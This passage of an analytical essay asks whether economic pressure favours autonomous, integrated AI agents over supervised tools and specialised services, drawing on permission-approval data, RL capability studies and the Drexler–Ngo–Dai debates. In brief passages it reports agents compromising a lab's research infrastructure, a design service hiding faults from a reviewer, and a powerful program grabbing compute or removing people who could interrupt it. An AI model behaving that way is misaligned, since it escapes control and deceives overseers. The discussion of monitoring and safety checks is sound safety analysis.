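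Company finances show a similar gap between the use of AI agents and the profit from AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents from companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Over the same year, the share of all respondents who attributed any of their company's operating profit to AI stayed at 37%.

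The survey records people's impressions and can't show how much agents in particular contributed to profit. It is still some evidence against a simple version of Branwen's argument, in which companies adopt agents because agents make them money. Many of these companies may be investing in the hope of later returns, or copying one another.

About 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of their company's operating profit to AI and called its value significant. In most parts of the business, these companies were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents. They were also more likely to have worked out how and when a human needs to check an AI's output. This is weak evidence, since there were only 92 such respondents and we can't tell whether the habits caused the profits, but it suggests that the companies gaining most from agents choose their checks carefully instead of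 removing them all.

### How much autonomy users grant

Programmers also decide how closely to supervise an agent. Users of Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to its maker, Anthropic, so small interruptions add up. In manual mode, the program asks for permission before actions such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point told the program to stop asking about commands or switched off the permission system, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with that system off.

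In August 2026 the company made software approval the default for individual and team customers. A separate AI program now examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive, or aimed at something outside the user's project. Among business customers, users who adopted this mode complete about 25% more pull requests, but they chose to adopt it and may have been more productive anyway.

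Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These results let us apply the condition for keeping a check. Suppose that one request in 1,000 conceals a dangerous command, and that reading each request takes a dollar's worth of the user's time. A user who catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands stops one for about every 7,400 requests, so reading them is worthwhile only if a dangerous command would cost more than about $7,400. If an automatic check is also running, the user contributes only by catching what it misses, which happened with 6 of the 1,053 dangerous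 commands in the experiment. The user would then stop one extra command for about every 175,000 requests, and reading them would be worthwhile only if a dangerous command would cost more than about $175,000.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers worked in a mock environment where they had nothing to lose. An engineer responsible for a company's live database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic still advises customers to review actions that could affect important live systems. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to defend approving every step as a serious safeguard, at least for routine work.

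People are much less passive when they have something substantial to judge. When Claude Code presents plans for approval, users reject 39% of them. Some of those rejections surely concern taste and not error, but a plan is worth reviewing because it takes a few minutes to read and can determine hours of work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a similar change in habits. Experienced users approve fewer individual steps in advance and instead interrupt more often when something seems wrong. The longest uninterrupted runs have passed 40 minutes.

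Humans may also be in the loop because the agent can't finish without them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's research staff use coding agents. By August 2026, the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Yet over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figures are approximate because an AI program judged which tasks had succeeded, and tasks with uncertain outcomes were left out.

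These interventions differ from the permission requests in Claude Code, where a user who approves 97 out of 100 adds little except delay. A researcher who redirects an agent halfway through a task may be the reason it succeeds, so removing the researcher could save time but cause the task to fail. How long agents can work without such help is a separate question about their abilities, and the answer has been changing quickly.

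OpenAI also added controls after a loss. In July 2026 it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down its training system, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company had presumably underestimated L, but it responded with more monitoring and stronger barriers around its agents rather than going back to having a person approve each step.

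### The redundant chief executive

All of these studies concern AI agents on bounded tasks, such as completing a pull request or running experiments that somebody has asked for. Even a company with 1,000 agents that reviews none of their code is evidence of demand for systems that act, but not for a single system that runs everything or for one whose goal has no end.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, suggests how the first demand might lead to the other two. In *Comments on CAIS*, a response to Drexler's model of AI services, he imagines a chief executive who takes strategic advice from one AI and has another carry it out. Once she can't improve the advice or its execution, the company has no reason to keep her. Ngo then expects the separate AIs to merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". According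 to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats people have described.

The first step of this argument applies the condition for keeping a check with p equal to zero. If the executive never prevents an error, her approval is worthless however large the company is. Amdahl's law adds to the pressure to remove her, because her share of the total time grows as the rest of the work gets faster. Suppose she spends a week deciding on a project that takes the company two years. Her decision takes about 1% of the time, and nobody would dismiss her to save that. If AI can do the rest in four weeks, her decision takes a fifth of the time.

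But the owners would gain by removing her only if her p were extremely low. If she costs $20 million a year and a disastrous decision would destroy a company worth $10 billion, she pays for herself by preventing one such disaster every 500 years. The owners could hardly learn from experience that she prevents fewer than that. They may also want someone who is legally responsible and whom they can dismiss.

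So far, automation has mostly moved people up towards her position instead of removing them from it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote most of the code by 2026, but the chief technology officer set its target. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up only a minimal share of what its agents produce, and that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. This may be because the agents aren't yet good enough at planning, and Ngo's argument is about what happens when they are.

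His second step, merging the separate AIs into one, doesn't follow from removing the executive. A company could dismiss her and still divide the work among several AIs, as in Drexler's open agency. Whether it would gain by combining them depends on the performance of integrated systems, not on how fast a person can read.

The open-ended goal is more closely connected with the human in the loop. When an AI's assignment ends, someone has to decide whether to give it another and what the new one should be. An end date works as a check, and a company that thought its checks were useless could avoid this decision by giving the AI a goal with no end date. But the saving would be tiny. Suppose the board of the $10 billion company spends $1 million worth of time each year deciding whether to renew the AI's assignment. The review is worth keeping if it has more than a one in 10,000 chance of preventing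 the company's ruin, so a careful board would keep it long after the company had stopped reading its own code. But a board that has accepted the AI's proposals for ten years without once improving on them may come to believe that the chance is lower than that.

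## Does being able to act make a system more intelligent?

In their question, Cottier and Shah compare an agent with other systems that are just as intelligent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen doubts that tools would be as intelligent as agents. Apart from his economic argument about slow humans, he argues that a tool that learns only from fixed data will fall behind an agent, because a system that can choose its actions can also choose how it thinks and what it learns from. If he is right, even a company that wanted only good advice would have a reason to build an agent.

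Branwen uses "action" broadly. In his sense, a neural network acts when it chooses which part of an image to examine closely or how long to work on a problem. It also acts when it picks its training examples or the design of the next network. The broadest kind of action affects the outside world, as when a system runs an experiment and learns from the result.

He thinks these choices help because a system learns very little from most data. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat learns little from another picture of a dog, and would learn faster if it could choose to see more cats.

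### An agent can always do nothing

Branwen offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, which makes it a tool. Where actions don't help, it performs as well as the tool, and where they do help, it can perform better. If A is the set of strategies open to the agent, T is the set open to the tool, and V(s) is how well strategy s performs, then

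$$\max_{s \in A} V(s) \;\ge\; \max_{s \in T} V(s) \quad \text{because } T \subseteq A$$

The inequality holds because adding options never makes the best option worse. But it compares the best possible strategies, which training still has to find. Branwen therefore assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration.

Either assumption can fail. Suppose a tool and an agent each get 1,000 training examples, and the agent uses 300 of them learning that its actions don't help. It has 700 left for the task itself, so it will probably do worse than the tool. A job that ends tomorrow may also be too short for any exploration to be worthwhile.

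As Branwen acknowledges, the proof is also consistent with tools and agents being equally intelligent. In practice, an agent's advantage depends on how much it can gain by choosing.

### Ten questions or a thousand

The gain from being able to act can be very large in active learning, where a system chooses which examples get labeled. Suppose a chemical is harmless to cells below some dose between 0 and 1 and kills them above it, and a system must find that threshold to within 0.001.

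If the system receives test results for random doses, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them, because 1,000 random doses lie about 0.001 apart on average. If it can choose, it starts with a dose of 0.5. If the cells die, the threshold is below 0.5, so it tries 0.25 next. Each test halves the range that could contain the threshold, and after ten tests the range is 1/1,024, or just under 0.001. In general, for a precision of ε,

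$$n_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon}, \qquad n_{\text{chosen}} \approx \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

To reach a precision of one millionth, the system would need about a million random tests but only 20 that it chose itself. Branwen cites this kind of comparison from Burr Settles's survey of active learning and calls it a toy problem.

In real problems, tests can give wrong results. If each test is wrong 10% of the time, a single error sends the search into the wrong half. Repeating every test seven times and taking the majority result brings the total to 70 tests, with about a 3% chance that any majority is wrong. Random tests would need some repetition too, so choosing each test still takes far fewer tests overall.

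The gain shrinks much more when results become less clear near the threshold, because the system runs most of its tests there. Suppose the threshold is the dose that kills half of all samples, and the system is testing a dose that kills 51%. It would need nearly 7,000 tests to be 95% confident that this dose is above the threshold.

Halving also works only when one answer rules out many possibilities. A system that has to learn 1,000 unrelated telephone numbers needs 1,000 answers, however cleverly it asks. Most subjects fall somewhere between telephone numbers and a threshold on a line. For experiments in statistics, Branwen mentions gains of 50% or more from concentrating on the quantities that are hard to estimate, which is useful but far short of a hundredfold improvement. He also admits that systems which make such choices are harder to build, may need much more computing power, and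 use up some data learning how to choose.

### What self-play added to AlphaGo

AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was at first a tool in Branwen's sense. It learned to predict the next move in human games. It then played against itself, with winning as the reward. According to Branwen, self-play took it from professional level to well beyond any human.

With self-play, the program learned to win instead of learning to move as a human would, and it could explore positions that had never come up in the human games. Self-play also addresses a weakness of pure imitation, which is that a program that has seen only good players' games may respond badly to terrible strategies, because good players avoid them.

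Imitation gave AlphaGo a starting point from which exploring was worthwhile. Branwen makes a similar point about a robot arm. Gripping takes a long sequence of precise steps, so a large collection of random movements would probably contain no successful grips, and a system could learn nothing about gripping from it. An agent that can already get close to the object can improve on its best attempt so far.

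Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. The rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games quickly, and every game has a clear winner. A system learning to run drug trials has none of these advantages.

### The "intelligence forklift"

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts that people will build agents and find them useful, and he doesn't insist on keeping a human in the loop. But he disagrees with Branwen about where an agent's intelligence comes from. He describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, as an "intelligence forklift" with a light adapter attached. The forklift is a network that learned to predict text, which took 99.9% of the computation. The adapter, which includes some reinforcement learning, turns the network into a chatbot, and a different adapter could turn it into an agent that trades shares.

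Barak's reason is that developers can correct a text predictor trillions of times, because the text already exists and each next word shows whether the prediction was right. A system that learns by acting has to wait for a result, so it gets corrected far less often. When it works on a maths problem, it may write thousands of words and then learn only whether the final answer was correct. Branwen grants much of this when he writes that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

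Barak's figure measures computation, though, and the last 0.1% of it could make a large difference to what a system can do. The figure also describes a model from before OpenAI's o1, one of the first models to use RL for reasoning on a large scale.

Static text also records what people learned by acting. A chemistry textbook reports experiments that chemists chose to run, so a model that reads it benefits from their exploration without doing any of its own. This works for what people have already found out. A superintelligent system would have to go beyond that, and it couldn't get the results of new experiments from a textbook.

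### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Researchers can test both views on language models. A developer first trains a base model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and may then apply RL to problems whose answers a program can check. Evidence that RL only helps the model use what it already learned from text would support Barak's view, while evidence that RL adds abilities the base model lacks would support Branwen's.

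Researchers try to separate these effects by giving both models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A large k therefore reveals abilities the base model has but rarely uses.

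In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method on mathematics, programming and problems that include images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on.

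| Steps of RL training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL made the model almost three times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but reduced the number of problems it could solve within 256 attempts. On 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, an RL model solved 19, while its base model solved the same 19 and four more. But on an easier set of problems, models trained with each of the six RL methods that Yue and colleagues compared slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts.

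They suggest that RL does less for language models than for Go programs because language has vastly more possible moves. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, could start from scratch and keep improving. A language model that started from scratch would almost never produce a correct answer, so it needs pretraining before it can get rewards. Most of the answers it then produces resemble what the base model would have written.

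Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show how this limits learning. A common form of RL has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and scores each one by

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average, and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, it scores about 2.65 and the others about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is the robot arm's difficulty again. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will produce a correct answer in fewer than one group in 1,000.

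Cai and colleagues therefore looked for problems near the limit of a model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied RL, repeating this for three rounds. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by an average of 0.5 points.

The new ideas in that experiment came from a teacher's written solutions, which is good evidence for Barak's view. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one could solve problems that its base model could not. But the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been trained with RL, so the static text may have passed on some of what DeepSeek-R1 had learned by trying.

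### Lucky guesses and unfinished answers

A base model given many attempts may reach the right answer by luck. Answers in AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did better after RL than before it on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

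This result depends on a smaller language model that judged the reasoning, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand. They also found little difference on easier problems, and no improvement on a set that included many physics questions.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Luck explains some of the base models' success, but probably not most of it.

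*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published RL models with the models they started from on physics and mathematics problems. The RL models improved mainly by finishing within the permitted length and reaching the right answer more consistently. They rarely solved problems that their starting models had failed in all eight attempts. The small number of attempts makes this finding more convincing, because a starting model that can solve a problem occasionally will sometimes fail eight times in a row, which exaggerates the RL model's advantage.

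*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that RL can also improve a model's recall of facts. Training on one set of questions improved the model's answers to other sets. The training could hardly have taught it those answers, so RL must have made it better at retrieving facts it already had.

### Evidence that some abilities are new

Systems that use tools may have more to learn from RL. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a model on questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where it first has to find out who the director is. Given 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt, the model solved 77 of 100 questions before RL and 81 after. A version trained to imitate expert searches on the same training questions solved 73.

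Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL extended what the agent could do, but the evidence is weak. Five questions were solvable only after RL, and one was solvable only before it. A fair coin tossed six times gives a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. The paper also attributes the improvement to a shift towards strategies the base model already had, which seems close to Barak's idea of an adapter.

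*KARL* (2026) makes a similar claim about another search agent. After RL, the agent's best result from two attempts exceeded the base model's best from 16. But greater reliability alone could produce this result. If RL raised the chance of solving a problem from 5% to 35% per attempt, at least one of two attempts would succeed 58% of the time, compared with 56% for 16 attempts by the base model.

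The results in *AuXSpec* (2026) are harder to dismiss. Its model writes formal specifications, which are exact statements of what a computer program should do. Within 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7% of 300 problems before RL and 96.3% after. It solved 33 problems that it hadn't solved before RL and failed one that it had. The gap was still narrowing at 256 attempts, so the starting model might have solved some of the 33 with a few thousand more. But after RL, the model solved more problems in eight attempts than the starting model did in 256.

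The choice of training problems may partly explain the conflicting results. In a controlled study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL added abilities, measured with 128 attempts per problem, only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were difficult but not out of reach. Difficulty matters because a model learns little from problems it already solves and gets no reward on problems it never solves.

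The order of training may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a partly pretrained model and improved its results whether it had one attempt at a problem or 32. When the model first trained on worked solutions, RL only made it more reliable.

RL may also teach a model to combine skills it already has. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and puzzles whose solutions had unfamiliar structures. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on separate skills did not reliably help with tasks that combined them, but practice on the combined tasks did. A new combination of old skills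 can be a new ability, and much research consists of finding such combinations.

Barak seems right that current language models get most of their knowledge from prediction. Even *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied RL to a trillion-parameter model and describes the results enthusiastically, calls pretrained knowledge "a rigid upper bound". But most of the other experiments used much smaller models, and RL at the scale of a leading AI company could give different results.

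A customer may not care whether an ability is new. RL that makes a model's first answer right is worth money even if the base model could eventually have produced the same answer. If the base model gives one correct answer in 256 attempts and nobody can tell which one it is, that answer is useless to the customer. Even if a program can check the answers, the customer still has to pay for all the attempts.

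### Choosing actions without open-ended goals

None of this requires the finished system to be an agent. The models that Yue and colleagues tested learned mathematics by trial and error, but they only display an answer, which makes them tools by Karnofsky's definition. If learning is separated from doing, as in Drexler's account, exploration can end with training. Branwen's argument therefore supports training systems through action more than it supports letting them act once they are in use.

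Some systems do need to act while they work. For example, the service that develops the drug company's liver-damage program would probably do better if it could choose which molecules the laboratory tests next. With a budget for 50 tests, it could pick the molecules for which its predictions were least certain. It would learn more by acting in the physical world, but its goal would still end when it delivered the program.

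A small amount of choice may also provide much of the benefit. In Branwen's example from queueing theory, a customer who can join the better of two randomly chosen queues waits far less than one who must join a single random queue, and further options add little. He uses this to show that choice is valuable, but it also suggests that a system can gain a lot from a short list of permitted actions.

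The AI system itself doesn't need the long horizon in his proof either. Exploration has to bring enough later benefit to justify it, but a company can fund it during training and recover the cost from thousands of later jobs that each last an hour.

Even a system asked a narrow question could develop instrumental subgoals. Branwen repeats Bostrom's warning that a powerful program might decide to acquire more computing power before it looks for an answer, or to get rid of people who could interrupt it. A fixed budget limits how far the system can act on such subgoals, provided the limit holds, but it doesn't remove the motive.

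One of Branwen's examples does involve effects beyond a single answer. YouTube had used a program that predicted which video a user would watch next. It replaced that program with an RL system that took account of the later effects of its recommendations. A developer of the system called it the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said that it could "lead the users toward a different state". YouTube gained by having its system pursue effects further into the future, which is an incentive to give a system longer-term goals. But the gain came from influencing what people watched later, and the system did not have to be better at predicting what they would watch next.

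## Does one integrated system outperform many specialised ones?

A company that wants AI to act for it can still choose between one system that does everything and many that each do a part. The drug company could give its whole arthritis project to a single AI that reads the papers, designs the molecules and plans the trial, or it could give each job to a different service. Either arrangement could have a goal that ends when the regulator approves the tablet, so this choice is separate from whether the goal is open-ended. The choice depends on which arrangement does better work for the money.

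### Specialists and the cost of unused abilities

Drexler argues that specialised systems are more efficient. Engineers who improve a vehicle for one purpose leave out whatever doesn't serve it, so a race car has little room for passengers and a bus is slow. He expects AI developers who care about cost to do the same, because abilities that a service never uses still take up memory and computing time.

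How strong this pressure is depends on how often the service runs. If a specialised program costs F to develop and s per use, and an existing general model costs g per use, the specialist is cheaper when the number of uses n satisfies

$$n > \frac{F}{g - s}$$

Suppose a program that predicts liver damage would cost $2 million to develop and one cent per molecule to run, while a general model would cost five cents per molecule. The specialised program pays for itself after 50 million molecules. A company that screens billions of molecules should build it, but a specialised program that writes two trial plans a year would not be worth building. Drexler points out that developers can spread the cost of training over every copy they run, but this favours the general model, because a model that does a thousand different jobs has more uses to spread the cost over.

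Drexler also thinks that most knowledge divides into largely independent subjects. A chemical manufacturer needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and its staff can learn these separately because each depends very little on the others. In correspondence with Shah, he added that subjects such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek probably have few direct links, and that this comes from the tasks themselves and would be true for any mind. Shah suspected that it comes from the limits of human minds, but admitted he didn't know how to argue for this.

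The main alternative to separate components is end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on the final result. Drexler asks what this could mean for a system that had to converse, drive and do AI research, since those tasks have different inputs and measures of success. He also doubts that practice at one task teaches everything the task requires. A driving system may rarely see a child chase a ball into the road, although children often chase balls in playgrounds. He would give it a component that had learned about people in many settings.

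Language models are a partial answer to his question, because predicting text gives developers a single measure of success that covers conversation, chemistry and programming. The example of the child also supports broad training more than it supports separate components, because a general model that has learned about playgrounds could use that knowledge when driving.

### What is inside the box?

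Drexler argues that a single general agent only seems simpler than a thousand services and a system to coordinate them, because the complexity of its abilities and their coordination is hidden inside it. He calls this "the illusion of simplicity". He adds that if somebody found a good way to coordinate abilities inside the agent, developers could presumably use it between services too.

This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that integration takes no work. But developers don't have to design what training can produce, as one of Drexler's own examples shows. A translation system from 2017 contained thousands of small networks, known as experts, and a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts all started with the same design and specialised during training. This arrangement allowed a model with up to 1,000 times the capacity for little extra computation.

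As Drexler argues, this is evidence that even a task that seems indivisible benefits from a division of labour. But nobody planned this division. Training produced both the specialities and the rules for assigning work to them, and the specialities were odd aspects of grammar and meaning that a person dividing up the work would not have chosen. The experts were also useless outside the system that had trained them. The example therefore supports specialisation, but it gives little support to building services separately and connecting them in ways people understand.

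### Work that doesn't come apart

Ngo accepts that AI services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything. He still expects integrated systems to outperform specialised ones eventually. His example in *Comments on CAIS* is writing the comments themselves, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them.

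The drug project has the same difficulty. Suppose every molecule that blocks a certain protein turns out to be toxic, which suggests that the protein was a bad target. A system that had chosen the protein and designed the molecules might notice this, but a design service given only the protein's name and a toxicity limit would have no reason to question the choice and wouldn't know the alternatives.

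Ngo argues that if people had to specify what each module of an AI does and understand what passes between modules, the system would perform much worse than one that learned its own internal connections, because people don't know how the best ways of thinking work. He doesn't object to modules themselves. End-to-end training was already outperforming other methods on fairly simple tasks when he wrote in 2019.

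Information theory gives one reason why the connections matter. If X is everything the biology service has learned, M is the report it sends, and Y is what the design service does after reading only that report, then

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;M)$$

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The design service can't use anything that the report left out. A ranked list of ten proteins leaves out nearly everything, whereas two networks that trained together could exchange thousands of numbers in a code that no person chose.

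The loss does no harm if the missing information is irrelevant, and Drexler and Ngo disagree about when it is. Drexler is surely right that work on celestial mechanics doesn't need information about ancient Greek, but Ngo seems right that designing a molecule to block a protein depends on what was learned in choosing that protein. The services could also reduce the loss by writing longer reports and answering each other's questions, which is much easier for a language model than for a human scientist.

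Ngo also argues that different jobs use the same faculties. The biology, review and trial-planning services all have to read research papers, weigh evidence and do statistics. He thinks putting those faculties in one system would be more efficient, especially if that system could learn new jobs quickly without retraining.

This has largely happened, since general-purpose models now do many jobs from instructions alone. But companies usually run copies of the same model in many separate roles. The copies share the same abilities, but each is given only the information for its own assignment, and no single system is in charge of the whole project. Ngo's argument therefore gives a company a good reason to use one model, but a much weaker reason to use one agent.

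Shah also expected integrated systems to win once developers had enough data and computing power, but he thinks harder tasks require more of both. With less than the required amount, a structured combination of parts does better. As resources grow, integrated systems would take over one task after another, while people used combinations for new, harder tasks. If this is right, the most ambitious AI systems will look modular at any given moment even though integration keeps winning, which makes the prediction hard to refute. Shah concedes that structured systems cope better with situations unlike their training, which matters a good deal to a company whose research is meant to find something new.

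### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo's objection to Drexler is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into something that competes with a unified agent.

The drug company might have 500 weak services, each doing one small thing, such as predicting whether a molecule dissolves in water. Somebody has to decide which services to use and what to do when their answers conflict. Ngo says this takes a broad understanding of the world. An AI overseer trained for the job would probably need very long practice runs, because it would have to carry out complicated plans and monitor the results. If it then had goals of its own, it could use the 500 services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into services too, in which case they disagree about how well a divided overseer would perform.

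If five services were each far better than any human expert, they would be easier to combine, but people couldn't easily check them. A chemist who reads a superhuman design for a molecule may not be able to tell whether it is brilliant or subtly wrong. Drexler's translator example shows that a system can be powerful without being ambitious, but not how anyone could tell whether a particular powerful service had ambitions.

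General-purpose models have made services much easier to combine than Ngo expected, because the models can all communicate in ordinary language. But they have also put a powerful system in nearly every role. A service that only formats the references in a trial plan may run on a model that could have designed the drug. Ngo's worry about powerful services therefore applies even where the company needed only a weak one.

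### Why companies stop growing

Whether to divide work among several AI systems is similar to an old question in economics about why companies exist. If markets are efficient, people could buy each task from whoever does it best. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that companies exist because using a market has costs. Buyers have to find suppliers, negotiate prices and enforce contracts, so a company does work itself when managing it is cheaper than buying it. The company stops growing when managing one more activity would cost more than buying it.

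Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that AI would let companies grow much bigger. Large companies can spread fixed costs over more output, but the cost of coordinating people grows faster than the number of people, which limits company size. Much of this cost arises because people want different things. Managers have to monitor employees, and employees hide their mistakes. If all the workers were copies of one AI with the same values, they could ask each other for information and get honest answers. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control the whole economy.

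A simple model shows how much depends on where the costs come from. Suppose a company with n workers has a fixed cost of F a year, and each worker costs c a year to coordinate with each of the others. For a large company, the cost per worker and the size that minimises it are approximately

$$A(n) = \frac{F}{n} + c\,n, \qquad n^* = \sqrt{\frac{F}{c}}$$

With a fixed cost of $100 million and a coordination cost of $1, the best size is 10,000 workers. If using copies removed 99% of the coordination cost, the best size would be 100,000, and if it removed half, about 14,000. In this model, companies grow "drastically" only if nearly all of their coordination costs come from conflicting interests.

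Shah doubted this. When he worked in large companies, he shared the company's goals, but its plan was too big and complicated for him to understand easily. Copies of an AI would have the same trouble if they knew different things, because sharing everything they know takes time and computing power. Dai replied that the merged company could be organised in divisions, an idea he took from the economist Robin Hanson. Each division would run like a separate company, and the chief executive would look only for the rare cases where coordinating them was worthwhile. The company would then need little of the communication that worried Shah, and it could still gain by having its divisions charge each other lower prices.

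Lower internal prices can raise total profit. Suppose one monopoly makes an ingredient for $20 a dose, and another turns it into tablets at no further cost. At a price of P dollars, customers buy 100 − P doses. If each monopoly sets its price to maximise its own profit, the ingredient sells for $60 and the tablet for $80. Customers buy 20 doses, and the two companies earn $1,200 between them. If they merge, the most profitable price for the tablet is $60. Customers buy 40 doses, and the merged company earns $1,600.

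However, two companies run by people could merge for the same reason. Copies of an AI make a difference only if quarrels and bureaucracy would consume the extra $400 in a merger between companies run by people. Competition law might also forbid the merger, although Dai thought it might allow monopolies in different industries to combine. Shah added that a large company can keep an inefficient division alive when competition would have closed it as a separate business. Dai pointed out that separate accounts would reveal the division's losses. But the company would still have no replacement if the division had become the only supplier of what it made.

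By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest are the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, because Hanson had told him that coordination can be quite poor even when everyone's values match. Neither had measurements, so the size of the advantage is still largely a guess.

Dai's argument supports unity but doesn't require open-ended goals. As *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* says, the copies could all be trying to do what one person wants. The argument also directly challenges Drexler, because services that different developers trained for different purposes could have conflicting interests, even if none of them had any ambition. For example, a design service trained to get as many molecules as possible past a reviewer may learn to hide the molecules' faults.

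### Do identical copies share goals?

Copies of a model have the same weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A copy's behaviour also depends on its context, which is the instructions and other text it is given. In today's products, much of what people would call a copy's goal is in that text.

Two copies of a model with identical weights can have opposite interests if they work for different owners. Suppose the drug company and its supplier use the same model to negotiate the price of an ingredient. The drug company's copy may pay up to $60, and the supplier's copy may accept as little as $40. Dai's remedy is for the copies to ask each other for honest information, but if the drug company's copy reveals its limit, the supplier's copy can ask for $60.

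Even identical instructions can create a conflict. If the drug company tells 20 copies to "make your own department's budget as large as possible", the copies will compete, because "your own" refers to a different department for each one. Copies share a goal only if it specifies the same outcome for all of them, such as keeping the company's total spending low.

Copies with a common goal may still disagree. After a month working on different parts of the project, one may have read 500 pages in favour of a protein while another has read the case against it. They should be able to settle this by exchanging evidence, and neither has a career to protect, so Dai is probably right that they would coordinate better than people do. His assumption that they share a goal is most plausible inside a single company whose owner writes all the instructions. His argument is therefore a reason to expect larger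 companies, but it doesn't give copies in rival companies a reason to cooperate.

Specialisation may also cause the copies' values to diverge. After writing his post, Dai recalled a paper by the researcher Carl Shulman about workers that are computer emulations of human brains. As Dai explains it, a company could choose the best mind for each job and end up with workers who have different values, or it could copy one mind and accept that it would be worse at some jobs. Dai thinks an AI could specialise and probably keep its values. That seems a safe assumption if the copies specialise by reading different instructions. If they specialise through further training, their weights change, so we can't assume that their values stay the same.

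Identical weights have another disadvantage, which is that the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss a fraction p of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a fault is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, both will miss the same fault only 1% of the time if their errors are independent, 5.5% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 10% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Copies of an AI could also share a vulnerability to deception. A rival who found a message that misled one copy could probably mislead all of them, even if Bostrom is right that an AI's modules would be perfectly loyal and leave rivals no disgruntled employees to bribe.

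### Searching in parallel

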